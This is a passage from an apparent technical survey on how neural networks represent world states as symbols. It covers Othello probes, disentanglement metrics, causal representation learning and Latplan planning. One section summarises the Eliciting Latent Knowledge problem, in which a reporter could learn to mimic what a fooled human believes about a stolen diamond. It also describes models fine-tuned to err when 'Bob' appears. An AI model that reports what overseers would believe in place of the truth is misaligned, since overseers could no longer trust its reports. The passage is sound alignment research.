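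Local rules are compatible with a board state, though people sometimes present them as alternatives. The rule for A4 updates the board, and the later neurons respond to arrangements on it. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they fitted their trees to the board decoded by probes rather than the true board. A commenter on the interim report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, once compiled, also performs a long series of local checks. Another noted that a transformer can't feed its finished board from one move back into the early layers at the next, as a step-by-step procedure would require. With eight layers for up to 60 moves, it has to work out much of the board in parallel.

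A probe can show that the network has the right value for a square, but this match doesn't show that the network reached the value by anything like the rules of Othello. If a rare position needs a rule that the network never learned, the match can fail there while average accuracy stays above 99%. The network also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked there, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the shortcuts seem to operate alongside the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such mixtures are typical of language models and are one way they differ from human thinking.

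### Finding variables without labels

Probes can find only the variables that an experimenter has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b,

where the dᵢ are learned directions, or features, the fᵢ are numbers of zero or more, and b is a fixed offset. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero for any given x, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

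For board games, researchers can check the features against the true board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced such tests for chess and Othello networks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applied the Othello tests to eight types of autoencoder, all with 8,192 features and roughly the same number active at a time. The autoencoders' F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Missing board information in the network can't explain the low scores, because the network was the same throughout and linear probes at the same layer were right on 99.4% of squares.

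These tests also reintroduce the experimenter's symbols, because they score features against "mine", "theirs" and "blank". A feature that tracked something else useful would get no credit. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* went beyond these labels and used autoencoders to study features for a disc's stability (whether the opponent can still capture it).

The directions that a linear probe finds for different variables can share structure. A linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, rebuilt these directions from one vector for each square, one for each label, and a shared matrix that combines them. Cao and colleagues fitted such a probe with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary one and lost only 0.2 percentage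 points of accuracy. This shared structure is closer to that of ground atoms, in which different objects share a predicate.

Chess networks represent useful variables that a list of pieces and squares would leave out. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on transcripts of chess games. Karvonen recovered the board with linear probes, and also found a representation of the players' skill that could be changed to make the model play better or worse. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents its best future moves and depends on these representations in some positions.

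These variables have names, but an agent may track something that doesn't. The robot in the kitchen example might track how far its gripper can travel before it touches something, without distinguishing an open drawer from an empty stretch of table. For one size of cup and one position of the drawer, a probe could infer open(drawer) from this distance. With a different cup the inference would fail, even though nothing had gone wrong in the robot.

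### Variables that the data never separates

A match can also be ambiguous because two variables always vary together in the data. *MetaOthello*, a framework by Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), describes a game as a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) changed both rules. In one variant, players could place discs next to existing ones without trapping anything, and in another, discs never changed colour.

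When discs never changed colour, a single probe could still read the board at every step, but editing the board became unreliable. Under the usual rule for legal moves, each square then determined the colour of its disc. A probe labelled "this disc is black" would therefore fit the data no better than one labelled "there is a disc on this square, and discs here are always black". The training games never included a disc of the other colour on that square, so the network could not have learned what should happen when only the colour is edited.

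Relative and absolute labels could cause the same problem in ordinary Othello. If an experimenter fitted a probe only to positions with black to move, "mine" and "black" would label the same discs. The probe would be accurate on new positions of that kind, and the experimenter might report that the network represents colour. With white to move, the probe would probably get the colour of nearly every disc wrong.

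### Eliciting latent knowledge

In Othello, a short program can supply the correct labels for any position. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* what happens when the labels come from people who can be fooled.

In their main example, an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault includes a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the network's latent state might represent the theft, because the network used that information to predict the video. The researchers want to train a "reporter", which this report calls a matching function, to take the latent state and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

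Two different reporters could result. A direct translator T uses the latent state to report whether the diamond is there. A human simulator H predicts the video and reports what a person watching it would believe.

| Case | Diamond in the vault | T | H | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief leaves an empty stand | no | no | no | no |
| The thief leaves a photograph | no | no | yes | "yes", or none |

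If the training data includes only cases that people can judge correctly, T and H agree on every label and have the same loss, and testing on more such cases won't distinguish them. If the data also includes a few convincing photographs, people will label them "yes". T then counts as wrong and H as right, so training favours H.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that preferring the simpler reporter may not rule out one that simulates a person, because doing so isn't necessarily harder than reading off a fact the network already has. If the network describes the world in unfamiliar terms, translating them into "the diamond is in the vault" could take a longer program than a model of human judgement. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness.

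Another reply is to improve the labels, for instance by giving people more cameras or help from other AI systems. This moves some cases from the last row of the table into the rows that people can judge, but the same argument applies to whatever still fools them. Requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another doesn't solve the problem either, because a person's mistaken beliefs can also be consistent.

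The main question is how much weight to give the worst case. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it produces H, but they do not claim that H is the usual result. The Othello experiments give some reason for optimism about ordinary cases, since the true board was a linear function of the activations, and a linear function is too simple to simulate a person. But a network may already represent what people believe, as a language model trained on human writing very likely does, and a linear probe could then read H as easily as T.

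Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. So simple probes can recover correct answers outside the cases that supplied their labels. This test is easier than the vault case, though, because the experimenters had created the mistakes and people already understood the variable.

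A mild version of the problem may arise much sooner in robots. Athalye and colleagues got their labels from a vision-language model applied to camera images. If a probe trained on such labels indicates that the cup is in the drawer, its output may reflect where the cup is or the label the vision-language model would assign to the image. An experimenter could distinguish the two in a simulator, which records the cup's true position. They would train the probe on the camera-based labels, then test it on episodes in which the cup rolls out of sight and the image is misleading.

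## Disentangled representations: one coordinate per variable

The probes in the Othello experiments could use every number in the latent state to find the owner of a single square. Disentanglement is stricter because it requires each variable to have its own coordinate or block of coordinates. Reading or editing one variable then involves only that variable's coordinates.

### The same information on different axes

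Suppose a robot's latent state consists of two numbers, which encode whether the kitchen drawer is open and whether the lamp is on. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the other. The table shows a latent state with one coordinate per fact, then the same latent state after a 45-degree rotation.

| Drawer | Lamp | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | on | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
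| open | off | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| shut | on | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| shut | off | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

A linear probe recovers both facts perfectly from either version. After the rotation, the drawer is open when the two numbers add up to more than 0, and the lamp is on when the second number is larger than the first. But neither number is enough by itself. If the first is 0, the drawer may be open with the lamp on, or shut with the lamp off. Opening the drawer or switching the lamp changes both numbers.

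Whether this matters depends on how the numbers are used. Another layer of the network can take any weighted sum of them, so it loses nothing. Researchers can also learn a rotation that separates the variables, as distributed alignment search does. But it does matter for operations that treat each number separately. Setting the first number to zero in the original latent state would erase the information about the drawer and leave the lamp unchanged. In the rotated version, it would turn (1.41, 0) into (0, 0), which puts the drawer halfway between open and shut and the lamp halfway between on and off. Thresholding each number at zero to get discrete symbols would fail for a similar reason.

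### Two definitions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition. The usual idea is that a change in one variable of the world should change one coordinate, or one block of coordinates, of the latent state.

Higgins and colleagues proposed a more formal definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It starts from transformations of the world, such as turning a turntable or moving an object sideways. The transformations must form a group G, which means that one can combine any two of them and undo any one of them. The group must also split into independent parts, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ, for example one part for turning and one for moving. If f maps world states to latent states, the representation is disentangled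 when:

- every transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on latent states;
- f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every world state w, so transforming the world and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then transforming the latent state;
- the latent space splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the transformations in Gᵢ change only Zᵢ.

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) gives a precise statement of the linear version, in which each counterpart is a matrix. A turntable's angle can then be represented by two numbers, its sine and cosine, and turning the table by 30° multiplies them by a fixed rotation matrix. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) points out that the definition does not fix how many dimensions each part has or which axes it uses. The representation therefore stays disentangled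 if it mixes the sine with the cosine, but not if it mixes the angle with the lamp.

The definition fits a kitchen poorly because some actions have preconditions and others can't be undone, so the actions don't form a group. For example, an agent can't put a cup into a shut drawer or unbreak a glass. The parts also aren't always independent. Pulling the drawer moves any cup inside it, so the drawer's transformations also change the cup's position in the room. This second problem would disappear if the latent state recorded the cup's position relative to the drawer.

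### DCI and the mutual information gap

The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The exact procedure, given in *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), fits a probe that predicts K variables from L coordinates. Rᵢⱼ is the relative importance of coordinate i for variable j, scaled so that the importances for each variable add up to 1. With a linear probe and standardised coordinates, Rᵢⱼ can be the absolute value of the weight divided by the sum of the absolute weights for that variable.

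Disentanglement asks whether each coordinate serves only one variable:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ.

Completeness asks whether each variable needs only one coordinate:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.

The overall D is the average of the coordinates' scores, with more weight on important coordinates, and the overall C is the average of the variables' scores. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

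In the original latent state, the probe for the drawer uses only the first number and the probe for the lamp only the second. Every Pᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, so D = 1. In the rotated state, both probes give the two numbers equal weight apart from the sign. Every entry of R is 0.5, so each coordinate scores 1 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 0.

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses no probe. For each variable v, it compares the most informative coordinate with the runner-up:

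MIG = (highest I(zᵢ; v) − second highest I(zᵢ; v)) / H(v),

where H(v) is the variable's entropy, here 1 bit. In the original latent state, the first number supplies 1 bit about the drawer and the second supplies none. In the rotated one, the first number settles the drawer's position when it isn't 0, which is half the time, so it supplies 0.5 bits. The second number also supplies 0.5 bits, and the gap vanishes.

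| Score | Original | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Disentanglement (D) | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness (C) | 1 | 0 |
| Informativeness (I) | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 |

Even small rotations lower D sharply. With linear weights as importances, D is 0.60 after a rotation of 5° and 0.16 after one of 20°, the angle that hid the two inputs in the AND network. D can therefore be low even when the variables are easy to separate again.

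D and C can also differ. If one coordinate takes a different value for each of the four combinations of drawer and lamp, and the other coordinate is always 0, each variable needs only one coordinate (C = 1), but that coordinate encodes both variables (D = 0).

Eastwood and colleagues add a score for explicitness, E, which is 1 when the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error, and use it to connect the scores to identifiability. Suppose there are as many coordinates as variables, and a coordinate has zero importance only if the probe ignores it. If D, C and I are all 1, each coordinate is an invertible function of a single variable. If only I and E are 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the latent state is an invertible linear mixture of the variables, as in the rotated example.

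They also warn that a large latent state can be easy to probe partly because it is large. On images described by seven variables, autoencoders with 5, 10 and 500 latent numbers scored 0.75, 0.99 and 1.0 for informativeness, and 0.74, 0.72 and 0.93 for explicitness. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the measures of disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness to the features that interpretability methods find.

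### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

All these scores require knowing the true variables. Locatello and colleagues proved that, in general, a learning method can't find those variables from observations alone.

Let d be how far the drawer is open and b how bright the lamp is. Suppose that both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other, and that a camera photographs the kitchen. Now define

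u = (d − b)/√2
v = (d + b)/√2.

The cloud of points (d, b) is round, so a rotation leaves its shape unchanged, and u and v are also independent bell curves with variance 1. u and v describe every photograph as completely as d and b do, and each photograph is equally frequent under either description. A method that receives only photographs therefore cannot tell the two descriptions apart, even though a latent state that separates d from b mixes u with v.

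The theorem states that for any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere). This holds even if the distribution is not rotationally symmetric, because one can transform each variable to a standard normal distribution, rotate, and then reverse the transformation.

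The theorem does not rule out success on a particular set of images. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, repeats that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But a method can do this only if it has built-in preferences that happen to suit the data.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods of the time, variants of the variational autoencoder that put pressure on the coordinates to vary independently. They trained 12,600 models, covering six methods, six strengths of this pressure, 50 random starting points and seven image datasets. The random starting point and the strength of the pressure seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels, and no evidence that such models made later tasks learnable from fewer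 examples.

They also found a technical flaw. These encoders output an average and a spread for each coordinate, and researchers normally use the averages as the representation. More pressure generally made the coordinates of latent states sampled from this output less correlated, as intended, but it made the averages more correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlated averages directly.

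### What actions and interventions add

An agent can learn more by acting than from a set of still images. If it pulls the drawer and the lamp doesn't change, only d changes, whereas u and v both change. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) states the general conclusion in its title. Time order can help even a passive observer. If the drawer and the lamp rarely change in the same frame, d and b each stay constant for long stretches, but u and v both change whenever d or b does.

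*CITRIS* (2022), by Lippe and colleagues, turns this idea into a learning method with a proof. In the kitchen it would work as follows.

1. Record a sequence of images. At each step t, also record a list Iₜ with one entry per variable, which is 1 if somebody intervened on that variable and 0 if not. The variables' values are not needed.
2. Encode each image as a latent state zₜ.
3. Learn an assignment of coordinates to variables. Each variable gets a block, and one further block holds whatever belongs to no variable.
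4. Learn to predict the next latent state from the current one. The prediction for variable i's block may use all of zₜ, but only variable i's own entry in the list of interventions:

p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, Iₜ₊₁) = p(z⁰ₜ₊₁ | zₜ) · Π p(zⁱₜ₊₁ | zₜ, Iⁱₜ₊₁).

5. Adjust the encoder, the assignment and the predictor together, so that the latent states preserve the images and the predictions are as good as possible.

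The restriction in step 4 breaks the tie. Suppose somebody sets the lamp to a random brightness and leaves the drawer alone. If the blocks hold d and b, only the second block jumps, and its predictor receives the lamp's entry, so it can account for the change. If they hold u and v, both blocks jump, but one of the two predictors doesn't receive the lamp's entry, so it predicts badly. Training therefore favours d and b.

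The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each state depends only on the one before, the rules of change stay the same, and variables do not affect each other within a step. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that the method also cannot separate two variables if every intervention affects both or neither. The method recovers only the part of a variable that interventions affect. If people move the cup but never repaint it, the cup's colour need not end up in the cup's block.

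Moving a drawer with a cup in it breaks the rule against effects within a time step, because the cup moves in the same frame as the drawer. An extension, iCITRIS, allows such effects, but according to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), it assumes perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. With robots, somebody also has to work out which variables each action intervened on, because motor commands don't come with those labels.

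CITRIS and its variants did well on several visually complex synthetic datasets. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) then tested CITRIS on a simple physical system whose true variables were known, and CITRIS failed to recover them. It also failed when the researchers replaced the real images and measurements with synthetic ones, so imperfections in the real data can't fully explain the failure, and the researchers could not determine its cause.

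### Separating groups of variables in agents

Recent work on agents mostly aims to divide the latent state into a few large groups by role, rather than give each variable its own coordinate.

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) started from a pretrained video world model with 350 million parameters. They froze its image encoder, trained a small network to re-encode each frame into four groups of 1,024 numbers, and then fine-tuned the dynamics model to predict the new latent states. The groups are meant to separate what the agent can control from what it can't, and what matters for the reward from what doesn't. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. In the kitchen, open(drawer) and holding(cup) would both belong to the controllable, reward-relevant group, and nothing in the method would separate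 them.

*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's motion from that of other objects. For each scene, the researchers combined four paths of the agent with four paths of the other objects, giving 16 sequences. Their method, FactorWorld, derives separate codes for the scene, the agent and the other objects from a frozen encoder's latent state. Training penalises changes in the agent's code when only the other objects' path differs, and changes in the other objects' code when only the agent's path differs. A code that never changed would avoid this penalty, so the researchers also trained each code to predict its own object's position and movement.

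Shi and colleagues measured the separation by dividing a code's average change when the other path changes by its average change when its own path changes. The ideal ratio is 0. In a grid world with a ball that moves by itself, FactorWorld lowered the ratio from 0.51 to 0.13 for the agent's code and from 1.21 to 0.15 for the ball's. The codes were harder to separate in two driving simulators. With the same type of encoder, the ratio for the other vehicles' code fell from 30.6 to 10.7 in one simulator and from 7.4 to 6.5 in the other. This code still changed more with the agent's motion than with the motion of the vehicles it was supposed to represent.

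Latent actions are codes for what changed between two consecutive video frames. A model can learn them from video without any record of the actual actions. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each code into four groups of 32 numbers and, during training, penalises groups that point in similar directions. One group is meant for slowly changing appearance, and the method does not assign meanings to the other three.

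The table gives one measure of separation and one measure of control for each system. It compares CausalDreamer with the pretrained model, FactorWorld with the planner without the separate codes (or with the frozen encoder, for the separation score), and GDLAM with the best earlier latent action model.

| Measure | Comparison | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|
| CausalDreamer: share of a background change that falls in reward-irrelevant groups, two tasks | 44%, 46% | 79%, 74% |
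| CausalDreamer: planning score on ten familiar tasks (random 0, expert 1) | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| FactorWorld: ratio for the agent's code, grid world | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| FactorWorld: success in the grid world | 78.8% | 82.4% |
| GDLAM: DCI score | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| GDLAM: success on simulated robot tasks (SIMPLER) | 57.3% | 66.7% |

### Better scores or better control?

Control improved in all three studies, but none of them shows convincingly that disentanglement was the reason.

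CausalDreamer's gain on familiar tasks is small and uneven. It scored higher than the pretrained model on six of ten tasks, and one task, in which a finger turns an object, accounted for about 70% of the total gain. A control model given the same amount of extra training but without the four groups scored 0.167, which is evidence that the extra training did not cause the gain. However, Jha and colleagues ran the control on only half the episodes and report no significance tests.

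On six altered versions of familiar tasks, the mean score rose from 0.246 to 0.307. CausalDreamer did better on the three tasks with a new background or object and worse on all three with a new maze. This pattern is consistent with the groups keeping irrelevant changes away from the planner, but Jha and colleagues report no result for the control model on these tasks. The fine-tuned dynamics model also doesn't preserve the division, because it can use the action to predict all four groups, and the planner's reward estimates draw on all four. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions.

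FactorWorld's gain of 3.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of −0.6 to 7.8, which includes zero. Shi and colleagues then gave the planner the ball's code from a different episode, and success stayed at 82.4%. The gain apparently did not come from current information in the ball's code, though the planner could still get such information from the full latent state.

In an earlier experiment in the same study, Shi and colleagues measured stability separately from usefulness. To test stability, they fixed the agent's position, the goal and 300 candidate action sequences, changed only the other object, and recorded how often a planner still preferred the same first action. They measured usefulness by how often the planner reached the goal in 50 episodes.

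| What the planner used to measure distance to the goal | Same first action | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full latent state | 40% | 20% |
| Agent's code only | 90% | 12% |
| Predicted position only | 62% | 22% |

With only 50 episodes, the differences in success are too small to rank the three. Still, the large improvement in stability brought no visible benefit. A planner can ignore the ball and consistently choose an action that gets it no closer to the goal.

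GDLAM has the largest gain in control but the least comparable scores. Yang and colleagues scored the codes against seven dimensions of the robot's true action, treating each earlier model's whole code as one group and GDLAM's as four. A single group that carries all seven dimensions can't specialise, so at least some of the gap in modularity, which they scored by group, comes from the scoring method. GDLAM's code was also more informative about the true action than the earlier ones, which could explain the better robot policies even if disentanglement didn't help. Removing the penalty for similar groups lowered the DCI score from 0.88 to 0.61 with little loss of information. Training robot policies on that less disentangled version would have been a good test of whether disentanglement matters, but Yang and colleagues report only the scores in their main ablation.

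Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, found that DCI scores and performance improved together in a different setting. Their agents had to infer hidden properties of a task, such as a simulated runner's torso length and target speed. Agents trained to predict several latent states ahead had better DCI scores than agents trained with reconstruction, and performed better on new tasks after a little experience. The same change in training caused both improvements, so this result can't show that one led to the other either.

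Disentanglement may have only weak effects when a flexible network uses the latent state, since the network can undo a rotation. It is more likely to help when a later step handles each coordinate separately, or when a change in the environment affects one group but not another.

### When variables go together

The examples so far assumed that the drawer and the lamp vary independently. In a real kitchen, somebody might usually switch on the lamp before opening the drawer.

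This makes it counterproductive to train for independent coordinates. If d and b have equal variances and are positively correlated, the mixtures u and v are uncorrelated, so training an autoencoder to have uncorrelated coordinates will favor u and v over d and b.

The scores also stop agreeing with each other. Suppose that "drawer open" and "lamp on" have the same truth value 90% of the time, and that the latent state has one perfect coordinate for each. The lamp's coordinate now carries 0.53 bits of information about the drawer, so MIG drops from 1 to 0.47 even though each variable still has its own coordinate. A linear probe can still put all its weight on the right coordinate, which keeps D at 1.

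The definition still applies, because it concerns what would happen if one variable changed alone, but testing it requires data in which one variable does change alone. Shi and colleagues produced such data by combining every path of the agent with every path of the other objects, and CITRIS requires steps with an intervention on one variable and not the other. If the lamp were wired to the drawer, no such data could exist, and the match would be as ambiguous as in the Othello variant whose discs never changed colour.

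Ground atoms create a stricter version of the problem, because some of them logically exclude each other. Moving the cup from the table to the drawer makes in(cup, drawer) true and on(cup, table) false, so even a perfect latent state can't give each atom a separate coordinate that can change while the others stay fixed. The usual remedy is to replace these atoms with a single variable for the cup's location, with the values "table", "hand" and "drawer". This variable can have its own block of coordinates, and it can change while the drawer and the lamp stay as they are.

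## Turning latent states into discrete symbols for planning

A classical planner can use a separate coordinate for the drawer as a symbol only if the coordinate is discrete. The symbol also has to take the same value every time the world is in the same state, because the planner compares states exactly, and it has to fit into rules about what actions require and what they change.

In STRIPS, a standard form for such rules, an action a has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, a set ADD(a) of atoms that it makes true, and a set DEL(a) of atoms that it makes false. If s is the set of atoms that are true now, the next state is

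s′ = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

which means removing the atoms in DEL(a) and then adding those in ADD(a). For "put the cup in the drawer", ADD contains in(cup, drawer) and DEL contains holding(cup). The two sets are the same in every state where the action is possible. This makes the rules easy to search with, but it is a strong requirement for symbols that a network has to invent.

### Latplan: planning with learned bits

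*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, a system that learns its own symbols from pictures of puzzles such as the 8-puzzle and LightsOut. In the 8-puzzle, eight tiles slide around a 3 × 3 board. In LightsOut, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. Both puzzles are trivial for a planner given a written description, so the difficulty lies in finding the symbols.

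1. Collect pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after one move. Nobody labels the moves or the tiles.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress each image into a string of bits and to reconstruct the image from them.
3. Learn an action model, which describes how moves change the bits.
4. Encode a picture of the starting position and a picture of the goal, and search for a path between the two codes.
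5. Decode every code along the path, so that a person can follow the plan as a series of images.

The bits need special training. Rounding ordinary activations to 0 or 1 afterwards would not work, because the decoder would never have learned to handle such inputs. Rounding during training blocks the gradients that the encoder learns from. In a later version, each bit during training is

z = σ((l + noise)/τ),

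where l is the encoder's output for that bit, σ is the sigmoid function, and the "temperature" τ falls from 5 to 0.5. Without noise, l = 2 gives 0.60 at the start and 0.98 at the end, so the network gradually gets used to values near 0 and 1. After training, the bit is simply 1 if l is above 0 and 0 if it is below.

The simplest action model turns every pair of images into its own rule. If the code changes from 0011 to 0101, the rule applies only when the code is exactly 0011, and it sets the second bit to 1 and the third to 0. Such a model contains only moves that appear in the images, so Asai and Fukunaga had to supply every possible move. As an alternative, they trained neural networks on a sample of moves to propose possible next codes and reject invalid ones. The table shows how many of 100 problems this version solved within three minutes. Each problem started at a state reached by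 a random walk of 7 or 14 steps from the goal.

| Puzzle | 7 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, handwritten digits | 72 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, photograph of a mandrill | 100 | 9 |
| 8-puzzle, photograph of a spider | 94 | 29 |
| LightsOut | 100 | 59 |
| LightsOut, distorted picture | 96 | 75 |

Asai and Fukunaga attributed the failures to timeouts, because each step of the search required many runs of the networks. The planner also had no explicit rules from which to estimate its distance from the goal.

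In a journal paper with the same main title, *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder and the action model together and allowed only STRIPS effects, so the encoder had to produce codes that fit those rules. They also trained a backward model, which predicts the state before a move from the state after it, and took the preconditions from that. On seven sets of 40 problems, which now included the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the best planner found 270 plans, of which 256 were valid. Without the backward model, the same planner found 213 valid plans.

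Some learned actions still fitted STRIPS badly. A STRIPS rule can set a bit to true or false, but can't flip it. An action that flips n bits therefore needs 2ⁿ rules, one for each combination of their starting values. In the Sokoban model with the best training score, 1,115 learned actions became 47,451 rules.

The figure of 256 is also a best case, because Asai and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most valid plans for each puzzle. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (Takata and Fukunaga, 2023) tested 60 combinations of settings on the 8-puzzle with digits. Only three gave valid plans of the shortest possible length for all 20 test problems, and 26 gave no valid plans. With one of those 26, the planner found a plan for every problem, but none was valid.

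### One state with two codes

A planner can also fail when the autoencoder reconstructs images almost perfectly. Suppose an autoencoder describes the kitchen with three bits. Bit 1 is 1 when the drawer is open, bit 2 is 1 when the cup is in the drawer, and the decoder ignores bit 3. Because bit 3 makes no difference to the reconstructed image, a little camera noise may flip it without affecting the reconstruction error. The training images include two moves:

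| Move | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer open | 000 | 100 |
| Put the cup in the drawer | 101 | 111 |

Opening the drawer leaves the cup outside an open drawer, which is also the situation just before the cup goes in. But the two photographs of that situation differ slightly, so it has two codes, 100 and 101. If Latplan turns each before-and-after pair into a rule, a planner that starts at 000 can reach 100 but go no further, because the rule for putting the cup in requires 101. The search ends without a plan, although two moves would have been enough.

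Asai and Kajino (2019) called this the symbol stability problem in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*. Unstable bits can also slow down a search that succeeds. Ten unstable bits could give a single state up to 1,024 codes, and a planner that reaches several of these codes will explore the same situation repeatedly.

The standard training objective encourages the problem. It includes a penalty for every bit, which depends on the probability q that the encoder gives to the value 1:

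q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

The usual choice is ε = 0.5. The penalty is then smallest at q = 0.5, so training pushes an unused bit towards being 0 or 1 with equal probability. Asai and Kajino discovered that the original Latplan code reversed the sign of this penalty. The mistake had made the bits less random, which Asai and Kajino considered essential to the system's early success.

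### Making the bits stable

Part of the randomness came from the network sampling its bits. Using a fixed cut-off after training removes this part, but noise in the images remains. Asai and Kajino's zero-suppressed autoencoder adds a penalty for every bit that is 1, so training pushes unused bits to 0 and keeps a bit at 1 only when this helps to reconstruct the image.

The 2021 version achieves something similar by changing the prior, the distribution that the penalty favours for each bit. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is smallest at q = 0.1, so an unused bit sits well below the cut-off of 0.5 and small changes in the image rarely push it across.

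Asai and Kajino measured stability by encoding noisy versions of the same image and calculating the variance of each bit. A bit that behaved like a coin toss would have a variance of 0.25. For the 8-puzzle with digits and 100 bits, the variance averaged 0.084 with the standard objective, 0.0086 with the accidental sign change and 0.0000037 with zero suppression. The number of bits in use fell from 100 to 51. When the network had 1,000 bits available, it used 68.

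Next, the planner received start and goal images with added noise. The table shows how many of 100 problems it solved, with 20 problems for each of five puzzles.

| Bits available | Original autoencoder | Zero-suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 43 |
| 64 | 6 | 48 |
| 100 | 6 | 33 |

The action model in this test contained every possible move, and both autoencoders solved all 100 problems with clean images, so a faulty action model can't explain the failures.

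However, lower variance did not always help. The 8-puzzle with digits had the largest relative fall in variance at 100 bits, yet the planner solved none of its 20 noisy problems with either autoencoder. This may be because the variance measures only how much the codes of noisy images differ from each other. If noise always turns a code into the same wrong one, the variance is zero, but the wrong code still does not match the one in the planner's rules, which came from clean images.

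The gains from the sparse prior were smaller. In one comparison, without the backward model and with the simplest search, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the number of valid plans from 186 to 211 out of 280 on clean images, and from 184 to 205 on noisy ones. Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary LightsOut and Sokoban. On the 8-puzzle with digits and a fixed goal, the sparse prior did slightly worse.

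### Checking plans when the bits have no names

Stable bits need not correspond to anything a person would name. For LightsOut on a 4 × 4 grid, the zero-suppressed autoencoder with 100 bits used exactly 16, the minimum for 16 lights. This does not show that each bit represents one light, because any one-to-one recoding of the 65,536 possible grids also needs 16 bits. In Blocksworld, an average move changed about 24 of the 100 bits in use in the 2021 model, although a person would describe the same move with a handful of atoms.

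Researchers therefore wrote a program for each puzzle that checked whether every decoded image in a plan showed a possible position and whether each position followed from the last by a legal move. Takata and Fukunaga show a plan that fails this check because its seventh image contains two zeros and an unclear digit. The plan was correct under the learned rules, but those rules wrongly allowed as many as 125 moves from a single state, while the 8-puzzle never allows more than four.

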